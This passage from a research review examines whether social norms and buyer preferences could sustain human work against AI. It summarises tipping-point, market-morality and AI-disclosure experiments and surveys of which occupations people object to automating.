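An earlier version of the study, *Integrating behavioral experimental findings into dynamical models to inform social change interventions* (2024), also reports that most people in one of its two settings ignored what others chose. A campaign that relies on tipping would be wasted there, so it makes sense to check first whether customers or firms respond to one another's choices.

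### When groups abandon a norm

*Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020) studied a norm that people had a growing reason to break. The researchers placed 1,020 students at the University of California, San Diego, in 54 artificial societies, most with 20 members. Sessions lasted less than 75 minutes, and students earned $36.10 on average, including $10 for turning up.

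In each round, randomly matched pairs chose blue or green. At first blue paid everyone more, so blue became the norm. Then, one by one, the students' payoffs changed until green paid everyone more. A pair that chose different colours suffered a penalty, which was larger the more people were choosing the other colour, so whoever moved first lost most. Andreoni and colleagues calculated the share of people who must switch before the rest gain by following:

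tipping threshold = 0.5 − 0.5 × (gain from switching ÷ largest penalty)

They set this threshold at different levels and, in some conditions, tried other ways of helping a society change.

| Condition | Societies that switched to green |
|---|---|
| Threshold of 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Threshold of 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Threshold of 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Members set the penalty themselves | 1 of 6 |
| 43%, with a poll of members' preferences | 5 of 6 |
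| 43%, with public information about typical preferences | 4 of 6 |
| 43%, in a smaller society | 3 of 6 |
| 43%, with a reward for early movers | 3 of 6 |
| 43%, with instant feedback on others' choices | 1 of 6 |

Their model predicts that change becomes unlikely once the threshold passes about 35 per cent, and it was right about the outcome in 23 of the 24 societies in the first four rows.

For a norm of human work, green stands for automation. Suppose an agency that automates alone would lose at most $70 of goodwill per contract. If AI saves it $10, the threshold is 43 per cent and the norm looks safe. If AI saves it $28, the threshold is 30 per cent, and every society in the experiment switched at that level. The norm would become fragile at a saving of about $21. An agency that automated alone would still lose far more than it gained, but some would move early because they expected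 others to follow. The earlier rule, that a firm keeps people until the saving exceeds the premium plus the expected sanction, may therefore be too optimistic for a whole industry.

However, everyone in these societies eventually preferred green, so an industry in which many owners or clients still want human work should keep it longer. When students set the penalties themselves, they also set them high and raised them over time, particularly after losing money in a mismatch. Groups may defend an established norm more strongly than their own interests justify, which would help preserve human work where it is still the custom.

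The finding about the poll is the most practical one for someone starting a norm. The poll changed only what people expected of one another, not the gain or the penalty, yet it worked far better than instant feedback, which often discouraged early movers by showing them how few others had joined them. But a poll would also speed the collapse of a norm whose supporters had privately stopped caring. Rewarding leaders worked less well because it did not help the slightly more cautious people who had to move next. Most of those who moved early would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue.

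### Correcting beliefs about what others think

Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) found in *Misperceived Social Norms* that polls can work outside the laboratory too. They gathered 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, in sessions of 30 men from the same area. In an anonymous survey, 87 per cent agreed that women should be free to work outside the home, but about three-quarters of the men underestimated how many others in the room agreed.

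The researchers then showed half the men the true figure for their session. Each man could take a $5 gift card or sign his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men who received no figure, 23 per cent chose the service, and seeing the figure raised that share by 9 percentage points. All of the increase came from men who had underestimated their neighbours' support.

Three to five months later, 16 per cent of the men who had seen the figure reported that their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 per cent of those who had not seen it. The shares reporting that their wives had been interviewed for one were 6 and 1 per cent. The study was too small to show whether more wives had found work, and about a quarter of the men were missing from the follow-up. A second experiment recorded behaviour directly. A survey company offered about 300 women a day's work conducting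 interviews, either by telephone from home or in shopping malls for 20 per cent more pay. Telling women that 82 per cent of young married men supported women working outside the home raised the share choosing the malls from 18 to 33 per cent, and the share who turned up there from 15 to 26 per cent.

*Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh, largely reproduced the underestimation. But the answers to its questions about how a mother's job affects her family followed a markedly different pattern, so people may misjudge one another's general principles without misjudging one another's views on the details. Similarly, colleagues might discover that they all want human judges but disagree about whether a judge may use AI to draft a ruling.

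The Saudi campaign had an advantage, because most of the men already held the view and families stood to gain income from acting on it. Information has much less effect when acting on it means giving up something people like. Regression to the Meat's *Burdens of proof for dynamic norms interventions* cites online experiments by Weikertová and co-authors (2024), who told people that meatless diets were spreading. Participants came to believe in the trend, but their preference for vegetarian meals shifted by only 0.07 of a standard deviation.

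A norm of human work falls somewhere between these cases. If people privately want human teachers and wrongly think they are alone, publishing a survey could help a great deal at little cost, but it won't make them willing to pay the teacher's salary. In Saudi Arabia, men who often discussed the subject with friends and relatives also misjudged others' views much less, so ordinary conversation may correct some of the misperception too.

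### Paying people to break a moral rule

Falk and Szech (2013), in *Morals and Markets*, tested how well moral convictions hold up when people are offered money. Each participant could save a laboratory mouse or accept money and let it die. The mice were real surplus animals that laboratories would otherwise have killed, and the researchers bought and cared for the ones that participants saved. Among 124 people deciding alone, 46 per cent accepted €10. In a market where a buyer and a seller bargained over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed, 72 per cent of the 36 sellers accepted €10 or less. However, *Markets Tempt* quotes Falk and Szech's finding that 27 per cent of people deciding alone refused even €50.

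Luetge and Rusch objected in *The Systematic Place of Morals in Markets* (2013) that real markets operate under rules and that the experiment didn't identify any institution that would do less moral damage. The comparison was also uneven, because people deciding alone chose once while traders had ten rounds in which to give in.

In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020) separated the effect of trading in a market from the effect of repeating the decision. Of 666 participants in Zurich, 604 could either share 20 Swiss francs or have the researchers give 60 francs towards surgery for a leprosy patient in India. The other 62 only rated how acceptable the choice was. With one decision, 41 per cent of people outside a market and 42 per cent of traders would accept 10 francs or less instead of the donation. With ten decisions, the shares were 69 and 75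 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Repetition explained the decline in willingness to choose the donation, and the market added little or nothing.

Those higher figures count anyone who gave in even once. The average level of restraint stayed steady from round to round, and classifying people by their typical decision gives 57 per cent in both settings. Whether one lapse matters depends on whether it can be undone. A shopper who buys a machine-made mug can buy a handmade one next time, but an agency that dismisses its translators in a bad quarter may be unable to rebuild the team. Employers also face this decision every time they set a budget, so the higher figures are probably the better guide for them.

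Markets may do more damage when each trader feels replaceable. Falk and Szech suggested that traders excuse themselves by thinking somebody else would make the deal anyway. *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2024) tested this with trades that cancelled donations for measles vaccines. When each person could trade only one unit, so refusing could reduce the total harm, 16 per cent attempted trades that brought them tiny gains at a comparatively large cost to the charity. When any one trader could supply the entire market, 83 per cent attempted such trades.

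Compliance with the norm collapsed even though participants in every market still considered such trades about equally inappropriate. To test whether a few unscrupulous traders had taken over, Ziegler and colleagues grouped people with similar moral preferences. Trade was just as selfish in these groups, which ruled out that explanation. People also traded more after learning that others were active.

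This is a serious problem for the ten agencies in the earlier example. Each owner can reason that a rival will automate the contract if they don't, and all ten can automate while sincerely disapproving of it. This excuse is weaker in a court or a legislature, where one person's refusal can stop the decision. Because people can do what they disapprove of, strong public disapproval of AI in some role is weak evidence that firms or customers will avoid it.

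The laboratory study closest to the problem of human work is more encouraging. In *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (2015), Bartling, Weber and Yao created markets where firms could make a product cheaply and harm a third person, or pay more to avoid the harm. In Switzerland, many firms and consumers kept choosing the responsible product, even at a higher price and under stronger competition among sellers. Ziegler and colleagues report that Swiss consumers made the responsible choice on average 14 percentage points more often outside the market than in it, though not every analysis confirmed this gap. The gap was slightly larger in China.

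Good conduct can therefore coexist with a cheaper alternative. That would preserve human work in part of a market, which may be enough for novels or restaurants but would not be enough for a norm that has to bind everyone, such as one against officials signing decisions they haven't read.

### When a fine becomes a price

If governments charged firms for breaking a norm of human work, they might weaken the norm instead of strengthening it. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini observed ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. After four weeks, six of the centres began fining parents 10 shekels (about $3 at the time) for collecting their children more than ten minutes late. Late arrivals roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents had apparently felt an obligation to the staff to be on time, but began to see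 lateness as a service they could buy once there was a fine.

Later work on blood donation shows that payment can weaken people's sense of duty, but does not always do so. Mellström and Johannesson reported in 2008 that a small payment reduced the share of Swedish women willing to become donors, but had no clear effect on men. Lacetera, Macis and Slonim reviewed field studies in 2013 and found that nearly all the rewards offered had increased donations.

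The risk seems greatest when the charge is small and people had been restrained mainly by an informal obligation. A modest levy on each job lost to AI could let a firm feel that it had paid what it owed society, and customters might agree. A charge large enough to make automation unprofitable would work without any sense of duty. Subsidies could have a similar side effect. If the state pays agencies to keep translators, the owners may come to see employing people as a service to the state, and stop when the payments end.

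### Small stakes, short games and fixed groups

The sums in these experiments were tiny compared with what an employer can save. In the earlier example, where AI saves an agency $60 per contract, an owner with a thousand contracts a year would save $60,000 a year by giving up human translators. Someone who turns down €10 to save a mouse might not turn down $60,000 a year to save a colleague's job. But an owner with more to gain also has a reputation, staff and long-standing clients to lose, so the results can't simply be scaled up. Most participants were anonymous strangers who would never deal with one another again, so the experiments lacked much of what sustains norms elsewhere.

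Norms could also become easier or harder to break over longer periods. The longest of these studies followed people for a few months, which is too short for a generation to grow up with AI tutors or for a profession to stop training recruits. But old habits, such as relying on human judges and teachers, may be harder to dislodge than habits formed half an hour earlier. In Centola and colleagues' model, lengthening each player's memory from 12 encounters to 100 raises the tipping point from about 24 to 40 per cent.

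The most important thing these experiments leave out is turnover. Participants who gave up money to follow a norm finished with less but stayed in the game. None of them went bankrupt or were bought out by an investor, and no newcomers joined who had never accepted the norm. The experiments can therefore show whether people's willingness to follow a norm withstands temptation, but they cannot test the claim by Kulveit and colleagues that competition will replace the people who are willing. A better test would run for many rounds, make the norm slightly more costly to follow in each, and replace the lowest earners with new players. It would also let some groups decide whom to admit, as a chess league can.

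## Experiments on whether buyers value human work

The translation agencies in the earlier example could charge clients $25 more for human work. If real clients would pay nothing extra, sanctions alone would have to keep translators employed. If the AI costs $40 and the chance of detection is 50 per cent, the sanction needed would rise from $70 to $120 per contract.

Experiments have tested whether people value human work more than AI work by measuring ratings, clicks and sales, and bids with real money. People usually rate a work a little lower when they believe AI made it. There is much less evidence that they also pay less for it, though an experiment with art prints suggests that they do when the work is rare and they get to keep it.

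### Ratings of the same work under different labels

Readers may prefer a novelist's story to a machine's simply because it is better. Researchers therefore give all readers the same text, but tell a randomly chosen group that a person wrote it and the rest that an AI did. Any gap between the two groups' average ratings must then come from what readers believe about the author.

Raj, Berg and Seamans, in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026), ran 16 experiments with 27,491 people. In nearly all of them, participants read a short poem or story by ChatGPT and rated it on a seven-point scale. The disclosure penalty, the fall in a work's rating when people learn that AI made it, averaged 6.2 per cent, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. At that average, a story rated 5.5 when credited to a human would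 be rated about 5.2 when credited to AI.

The penalty for AI-labelled texts is small, but nothing Raj and colleagues tried reliably removed it. They changed the narrator, swapped human characters for animals and aliens, had people read about AI's emotional abilities, and gave the AI a name and a face. Readers also found the AI-labelled texts less authentic, and once the researchers accounted for this, the label had no further effect on ratings. This fits the idea that people want a real person behind a story, but readers who disliked the label might have marked the text down on every question, including the one about authenticity.

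The same team had found no meaningful effect in an earlier paper, *Art-ificial Intelligence* (2023). They later suggested that people may have reacted differently while ChatGPT was still a novelty. Reactions could have changed again since June 2024, when the last of the 16 experiments ran.

In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) found that the author credit had no average effect on ratings of short fiction. Each of the 254 participants read one of two 200-word stories, both written by Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The story was credited to "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer", credited to Claude, or shown without an author. The average ratings were 4.72 with the human name, 4.52 with Claude's and 4.37 with none.

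The gap between the human and AI labels is about 4 per cent, close to the 6.2 per cent that Raj and colleagues found. With only about 80 readers per label, the true gap could be anything from a 0.6-point penalty for the AI label to a slight advantage. The two results are therefore compatible, and the larger study is the better guide. The low score for stories without an author is harder to explain as dislike of AI, though it could be chance.

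The label did change how much work readers thought had gone into the story. They guessed that J. Taylor had spent about 148 minutes on it and Claude about 6, and people who guessed a longer time enjoyed it more. The label's effect also varied with readers' attitudes to AI. Those who disliked AI were less willing to recommend the AI-labelled story, while enthusiasts showed little or no such reluctance. Of the 300 people recruited, 43 could not recall the author line minutes after seeing it, so a small label on a real product may have even less effect.

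For *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) took 30 passages from *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells one dull incident on a bus in 99 ways, and had the AI model GPT-4 write its own version of each. When 556 people chose the passage that better fitted a given style, they picked the AI's version 55.3 per cent of the time without labels, 47.8 per cent with correct labels and 61.5 per cent with the labels reversed. Both sets of labels shifted choices by about 7 percentage points toward the passage labelled as human. Some of this shift may be due to Queneau's fame, because the human label named him.

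Thirteen AI models faced the same choices, and the labels shifted their choices two and a half times as much as people's. Neutral labels without Queneau's name had a similar effect on the models. If AI systems come to choose what people read and the labels are accurate, the models' preference for text labelled as human-written could help human writers more than readers' own preferences do.

Without labels, a preference for human work may do human artists little good, because buyers may pay extra for AI-made work that they believe is human. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether a person or an AI had made each of 50 pictures. The median respondent got 60 per cent right. People were 22.1 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made when it was their favourite, whether a person or an AI had made it. Among those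 most hostile to AI art, 47 per cent chose an AI-made favourite. In every opinion group, at least a third of respondents had an AI-made favourite that they believed was human-made.

### Clicks and car sales

People lose nothing by giving a low rating, so researchers have also looked at what they do when they don't know that anyone is studying their opinion of AI.

*The Impact of Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness* (Lee, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) compared adverts by human experts with adverts that AI had modified or created from scratch. The modified adverts did no better than the experts' originals, but the adverts created from scratch did. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* reports that the AI-created adverts got up to 19 per cent more clicks, and that telling people about the AI cut clicks by 31.5 per cent. Dataïads, a company that sells advertising software, reports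 click rates from a live campaign for beauty products of 4.44 per cent for AI-created adverts and 3.73 per cent for the experts'. If disclosure cut the AI adverts' rate by 31.5 per cent, it would fall to about 3.0 per cent, below the experts' rate. The advertiser would then get the most clicks by using AI without disclosing it.

*AI in disguise* points the same way, with data on more than 16 billion ad views. Adverts with AI-generated images drew more clicks than those with human-made images, but only if the images did not look like AI. Viewers may not care who the designer is, though, because someone who learns that AI made a picture of glossy hair may reasonably doubt what the shampoo does. AI's advantage may be growing, since INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026) describes a system that beat human designers by accounting for more than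 how attractive an image is.

*When AI Disclosure Backfires*, by Choi, Ghose and colleagues, reports an experiment with 152,634 users of a car-sales platform in Asia between November 2024 and August 2025. The average car cost about $62,000. One group of users saw no summary of other customers' reviews. The other six groups saw summaries that differed in whether they mentioned weaknesses and whether the label credited an AI, a human editor or nobody. Each group had between 21,000 and 23,000 users.

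| Review summary | Dealer appointments | Cars bought |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,741 | 60 |
| Strengths and weaknesses, no label | 1,752 | 70 |
| Strengths and weaknesses, human label | 1,709 | 97 |
| Strengths and weaknesses, AI label | 2,164 | 38 |
| Strengths only, no label | 1,934 | 85 |
| Strengths only, human label | 1,905 | 110 |
| Strengths only, AI label | 1,768 | 87 |

When summaries mentioned weaknesses, the AI label led to about a fifth more appointments than no label but roughly half as many purchases. Choi and colleagues think that shoppers trusted the AI because it had processed so many reviews, so they took the strengths seriously enough to visit a dealer and the weaknesses seriously enough not to buy. This explanation is supported by the results for summaries without weaknesses, where the AI label made almost no difference to purchases. The fall in sales is therefore weak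 evidence of a preference for human work.

People who saw the human label bought 207 cars across both kinds of summary, compared with 155 for people who saw no label. These are small numbers, and chance could explain the difference for summaries that mentioned weaknesses. Even if the effect is real, nobody paid more for a car or a summary because a person had written the summary. Shoppers wanted reliable information and perhaps trusted an editor to provide it. If so, they would have no reason to prefer the editor once they believed AI was more reliable.

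### Bids with real money

In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 per cent of survey respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work than for AI-made work. Respondents didn't have to pay anything, so the figure shows only what they said they would do.

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people the beginning of a short story labelled as human or AI work. Participants rated it, then stated how much money and effort they would give up to read the rest. The AI label lowered the ratings, but not what people would give up or how long they spent reading. Asked afterwards, almost 40 per cent said they would have paid less for the same story from an AI. Abel and Johnson point out that many people therefore seem unaware of the gap between their opinions and their choices. In one of the experiments by Raj and colleagues, 864 readers could give up a 10-cent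 bonus to read another sample. The AI label again lowered ratings but had no detectable effect on that choice.

In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) built a small market in computer games, with 1,025 American participants across three studies. They tested whether people have better taste than AI in designing what other people enjoy, and whether buyers value a human designer for the designer's own sake.

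In the first study, 296 people each designed three games. Every game started out plain and black-and-white, such as a simple version of Tetris. The designer told an AI coding agent how to improve it in three rounds of messages, and played the current version between rounds. For comparison, the researchers asked another AI to make the same starting game more creative, engaging and fun, and passed its single reply to the same coding agent. That AI could not try the game or ask for further changes.

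The designers then became buyers. Each stated the most they would pay to play someone else's game for at least a minute instead of the plain version. A computer drew a random price between zero and $1, and the buyer got the game at that price only if the price was below their stated maximum. Buyers did best by being honest because their stated maximum didn't affect the price. Understating it could make them miss a game at a price they would have accepted, and overstating it could make them pay more than the game was worth to them. Designers earned whatever maximum the buyer stated.

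Buyers would pay $0.47 on average for the AI's games and $0.37 for people's. For the second study, Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 180 game developers, graphic designers and other creative professionals. In the third, 549 new buyers valued games by amateurs, professionals and the AI, and they would pay less for the professionals' games than for the AI's. Buyers found the AI's games more fun, more creative and more polished, and no group of outstanding human designers beat the AI's best work. Amateurs had expected buyers to pay 9 cents more for their own games than for the AI's, and professionals had expected 17 cents more, but both groups changed their minds as soon as they read the AI's idea.

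Some buyers were told whether a person or an AI had designed each game, and others were not. Across the studies, the AI's games fetched 6.8 cents more than people's when buyers were not told and 6.0 cents more when they were, so revealing the designer made almost no difference. Buyers who were told later recalled the designer correctly for 92.8 per cent of games, so inattention doesn't explain the result. Buyers who were not told hadn't already guessed who made what, since they thought the AI's games were about as likely to be human-designed as the games people had made. Knowing that the designer would receive the money also made no difference.

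The result is only weak evidence against a small premium. The change from 6.8 to 6.0 cents is a human premium of 0.8 cents, with a margin of error of roughly 6 cents either way. If the 6.2 per cent disclosure penalty carried over directly into prices, it would be about 2 cents on a 37-cent game, too small for this experiment to detect. The experiment does make a premium of 10 cents unlikely, and people would have needed about that much to match the AI in the first study.

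Imas reports an experiment, run with Graelin Mandel, in which people bid for physical art prints. The descriptions varied in what part AI had played in making the print and how many copies existed. People valued human-made prints 44 per cent more when only one copy existed, and AI-made prints 21 per cent more. Imas thinks this is because AI work feels reproducible however few copies exist.

The two figures measure how much being the only copy raises the price of each kind of print, not the premium for human work. Suppose both kinds sell for $20 when there are many copies. The only copy of the human print would then sell for $28.80 and the only copy of the AI print for $24.20, a human premium of 19 per cent. In this example, the whole premium comes from uniqueness, because mass-produced human prints earn none.

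### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement is between results based on opinions and results based on payments. Abel and Johnson found both kinds of result in the same people, which is stronger evidence than comparing separate studies of different products. People can express a view about AI in a rating without spending anything, and many seem to drop that view when they have to act on it. But this can't explain the result for art prints, because people bid on those too.

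The kind of product probably matters too. People use a one-minute game or the end of a short story once, and they lose nothing if a thousand others enjoy it. A print hangs on a wall for years, and its owner may like knowing that nobody else has one. The results fit this distinction, but no experiment has yet compared the two kinds of product directly. Heinrich et al. (2026), in *Valuing AI Art*, registered auctions of artworks and of mugs printed with poems, planned for June and July 2026. Some bidders would know whether a person or an AI had made the picture or poem, and others would not. People keep both kinds of object, but a mug is far less exclusive than an artwork, so a premium for human work on both would suggest that ownership matters even without rarity.

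Another possible reason is that an AI wrote the code for every game in Conlon and Schwardmann's market, so buyers compared a person working with AI to an AI working alone. Readers may see little difference between the two. Raj and colleagues gave 1,572 people prize-winning stories that humans had written between 2018 and 2022. Telling readers that an AI had written the story lowered its score by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale, and telling them that a person had written it with AI lowered the score by the same amount. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* likewise found that the bias against AI-labelled art persisted when the AI had only assisted a human artist.

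If buyers of games think the same way, both kinds of game had already lost whatever premium human work might earn, and revealing the designer could not restore it. This can't explain Abel and Johnson's result, because they compared a story labelled as human with one labelled as AI, but it seriously limits what the games experiment can show. It would also be bad for human workers. Most of them already use AI or soon will, so a premium that disappears at any sign of AI would protect only the few who avoid it altogether.

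Finally, in all these experiments with money, buyers chose more or less in private. People who buy a human-made table or hire a live band usually expect guests to notice, and may pay partly for that. Imas doubts that showing off is necessary. In his experiments with Kristof Madarasz, anonymous buyers would pay roughly twice as much for an identical product after learning that a random group of others could not have it. But no experiment has tested whether an audience would add to the premium for human work.

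The most reasonable estimate for now is that buyers pay little or nothing extra for human involvement in cheap things that they use once, and perhaps substantially more for it in unique objects. That would give some support to Imas's idea of a relational sector, but the experiments used games, stories and prints. None tested whether people would pay more for a human teacher, nurse or therapist, whose company is part of the service. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that letting buyers get to know a producer might work better than a label.

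### From a taste to a norm

None of the experiments with money measured what buyers thought other buyers did or approved of, so the results don't show whether buyers were following a norm or their own taste. Even a large premium for human work could reflect taste alone. Someone who pays $28.80 for a unique human-made print may simply like it, as a shopper may prefer a human baker's bread. A small premium doesn't rule out a norm, since people may follow norms they privately dislike.

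An experiment could change buyers' beliefs about what others buy and what others think one ought to buy, then test whether their purchases change. Groups of about 20 buyers would choose repeatedly between a human-made product and a cheaper AI-made one of equal quality. Before each choice, the researchers would show some buyers a real earlier group in which most people had bought the human version, and others a group in which few had. Separately, they would vary how many people in the earlier group had said that one ought to buy it. Buyers who simply prefer human work would pay the same premium in every case, while buyers following a norm would pay more when they believed both that most others bought the human version and that most thought it right to do so than when either belief was missing.

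The experiment should also test whether group members punish those who buy the AI version. After each round, members could see who had bought it and either give up some of their own money to fine that person or refuse to deal with them in the next round. If nobody did either, the group might still share a habit or a taste, but little would stop its norm from weakening as the price gap grew.

The product should be something that buyers keep and that a person made without AI, to avoid the problems with the one-minute games. The experiment would also need to be large, because detecting a premium of 2 cents on a 37-cent game would take at least ten times as many buyers as Conlon and Schwardmann had. However, beliefs about other people might have a bigger effect than a label.

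Such a design could also distinguish the effect of a norm from the pleasure of owning something rare. People who buy human work to stand out will pay more when few others have it, whereas following a norm means paying more when most others do. If the premium on art prints comes mainly from a wish to stand out, a successful campaign for human work could shrink it by making human work ordinary. Unique pieces might keep their premium, but a norm that covered everyday goods and services would have to rely on approval and disapproval rather than the wish to stand out.

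## Surveys and workplace studies of objections to AI

The experiments with buyers used games, stories and art prints, and few people make such things for a living. The evidence that people object to AI in most other jobs, such as clerk, nurse or planner, comes from surveys, where respondents give up nothing by objecting. Workplace studies also show how people treat a colleague who uses AI.

### Which jobs Americans would give up

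For *Performance or Principle* (October 2025), Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School surveyed 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations. Each person rated ten occupations chosen at random, so each occupation received about 25 ratings. *Morally Repugnant AI?* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026) describes the procedure. Participants read a standard description of a job and said whether AI, with its current abilities, should assist the workers with their core tasks, and whether it should take over those tasks completely. They then answered again while imagining AI that outperformed people in the job at a much lower cost. Automation had majority support for 30 per cent of occupations with current AI and 58 per cent with the imagined AI.

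Friis and Riley distinguish two kinds of objection. A performance objection is that AI isn't yet accurate, reliable, fast or cheap enough, so the objection should disappear as AI improves. A principled objection remains even if AI would do the job better and more cheaply. To measure principled objections directly, they asked people how much they agreed with seven statements, such as "No matter how advanced AI becomes, this job should remain off-limits to machines." They averaged the answers on a scale from 1 to 7 and classed the use of AI in a job as morally repugnant if the average was reliably above the midpoint of 4.

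About 12 per cent of occupations, or roughly 113, met that test. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) reports the highest score for clergy (5.91), followed by childcare workers (5.86), marriage and family therapists (5.64), administrative law judges and similar officials (5.62) and athletes (5.52). File clerks scored lowest at 2.17, just below search marketing strategists (2.31) and transportation planners (2.38).

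Friis and Riley's figures suggest more caution about their conclusion that most resistance is about performance, which the Berkman Klein Center's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026) repeats. About 658 occupations lacked majority support for automation today. Some 266 of them gained it when people imagined better and cheaper AI, but the other 392 did not. Another article about the survey, also titled *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), lists bakers, nuclear reactor operators and sports medicine physicians among the 392. Most of the 392 also did not meet the test for repugnance, so for many jobs people neither strongly condemn automation nor want it.

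The 12 per cent figure also depends on the size of the survey. With only 25 ratings, an occupation whose average is slightly above 4 usually counts as ambivalent. A larger survey would probably have classed more jobs as repugnant and more as clearly acceptable.

People object to AI in only some of the jobs that matter for human influence. They object to it in childcare, where adults pass their values on to children, and in the work of officials who rule on disputes. But respondents had little moral objection to AI doing the work of a transportation planner, who helps decide where a city builds its roads, or a search marketing strategist, who affects what people find online. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* lists caregiving, emotional labour, public speaking and spiritual leadership as the common features of the jobs where people object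 to AI. People seem to object most where they would deal with AI in person, but much of the work that shapes society happens out of their sight.

Respondents were also far more accepting of AI as an assistant. About 94 per cent supported using today's AI to help workers, and nearly 96 per cent supported using the advanced version. That approval could easily extend to the planning officer who signs AI drafts unread, since the officer still holds the job. Downes and colleagues found that professionals make finer distinctions about their own work. One academic would let AI pick out the key points for a lecture but not write the whole lecture. Someone in marketing would let it extend an existing promotional image but not create an entire show poster. A norm that protected occupations without regard to tasks would miss these distinctions, and an employer could follow it while giving most of the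 work to AI.

Friis and Riley report that the occupations where people resist AI tend to pay more and employ a disproportionate share of white and female workers. A norm based on present opinion would therefore do little for file clerks, and it might widen economic and racial inequality while narrowing the gap between men and women. This adds to the earlier worry that such norms protect people who are already advantaged.

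### Opposition that evidence doesn't change

Objections to AI's performance fade as machines improve, so a lasting norm needs supporters who object on principle. In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and five co-authors looked for such principled objections. They first analysed 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found that headlines about AI used moral language at least as much as those about vaccines and genetically modified food. The sharpest rise in moral language about AI came within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in late 2022.

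Headlines show what editors publish, which may differ from what readers think. American editors may also be unusual. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) finds that North American news stories about AI emphasize risk, exploitation and greed more, and progress and cooperation less, than stories from other regions.

The surveys in the same project are more informative. Representative samples of Americans gave their views on several uses of AI, including art, companionship and legal work. Depending on the use, 6 to 44 per cent opposed it outright, and most of these opponents said they would still oppose it if it proved safe and beneficial. They also tended to object as much to limited use as to widespread use, and to think it wrong everywhere. They typically gave practical reasons for their opposition, but their other answers suggest that addressing those reasons would not win many of them over.

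This conflicts less with the Harvard results than it first appears, because Friis and Riley counted the jobs in which most people accept AI, while Oldemburgo de Mello and her co-authors studied the people who object to it. If just over half of opponents are immovable, those immovable opponents make up about 3 per cent of the public for the least opposed use and 22 per cent for the most opposed. The second figure is close to the roughly 25 per cent needed to change a group's convention in the naming game run by Centola and colleagues. However, the minority in that experiment were confederates who kept to their choice in every round, whereas survey respondents only had to give an opinion.

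There is some evidence that people who object morally to AI act on their objections. Researchers invited survey participants back 75 and 573 days later for a task in which using AI would have benefited them. People whose moral objection had been one standard deviation stronger used AI 42 per cent less. This is better evidence of conviction than a survey rating, because these people gave up a benefit. However, they limited only their own use of AI and did not sanction anyone else, and a person who only avoids AI puts little pressure on an employer who adopts it. Oldemburgo de Mello worries about this kind of withdrawal in a 2026 essay, *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most*.

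The survey answers also suggested that people hold one general moral attitude to AI rather than judging each use separately, so someone who objects to AI art is likely to object to AI lawyers too. This could help a campaign recruit supporters for a new cause, but the most committed supporters may not care much about limiting the norm to a few roles that matter for influence.

### What makes a use of AI seem wrong

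People largely agree about which uses of AI are worse, even if some object to AI more than others do. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, asked 589 Americans to judge 12 uses each from a set of 100. Participants ticked whether each use was risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural or likely to reduce accountability, then rated how acceptable it was from 1 to 7. The researchers predicted each use's average rating from the shares who ticked each quality, using a formula fitted to the other 99 uses. These predictions accounted for 91.4 per cent of the variation in average ratings, compared with 69.6 per cent using risk and benefit alone.

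Some of this accuracy may be circular, since people who dislike a use of AI may tick every bad quality on the list. Eriksson and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis, giving equal weight to people who accepted a use and people who rejected it. The five qualities still predicted 46.6 per cent of the variation.

For 40 uses by organisations, the fitted formula was:

acceptability = 5.92 + 1.05 × benefit − 1.64 × risk − 2.27 × dishonesty − 2.62 × unnaturalness − 0.99 × reduced accountability

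In the formula, each quality is the share of respondents who ticked it, from 0 to 1. Having an AI robot give lectures in place of a human teacher scored 3.72, slightly on the unacceptable side. If nobody thought it risky and everyone saw a benefit, the formula would give it about 4.8, even if more than half of respondents still found it unnatural. So better performance could make this use acceptable without changing people's moral view of it, much as in the Harvard survey.

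Replacing a worker because an AI does the job more efficiently scored 3.68, below the 4.05 the formula predicts. The gap may reflect an objection to the job loss itself, which is not one of the five qualities, but it could also be chance, since only about 70 people rated each use. Either way, a score this close to the midpoint is weak support for a general norm against replacing workers. People objected much more to letting AI make hiring decisions without human review, which scored 2.73. About two-thirds of raters thought it reduced accountability, so a campaign for human influence might do better to focus on who is accountable for decisions than on protecting jobs for their own sake.

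### Whether objections fade with use

People may stop objecting as they get used to AI. In the survey by Eriksson and colleagues, people with more experience of AI found its uses more acceptable, but the correlation was only 0.22, so experience accounted for about 5 per cent of the differences between people. Experience with a particular use was associated with acceptance of it, even for uses by organisations, which people may not have chosen. Eriksson and colleagues suggest a loop in which acceptable uses spread, people become familiar with them, and acceptance grows further.

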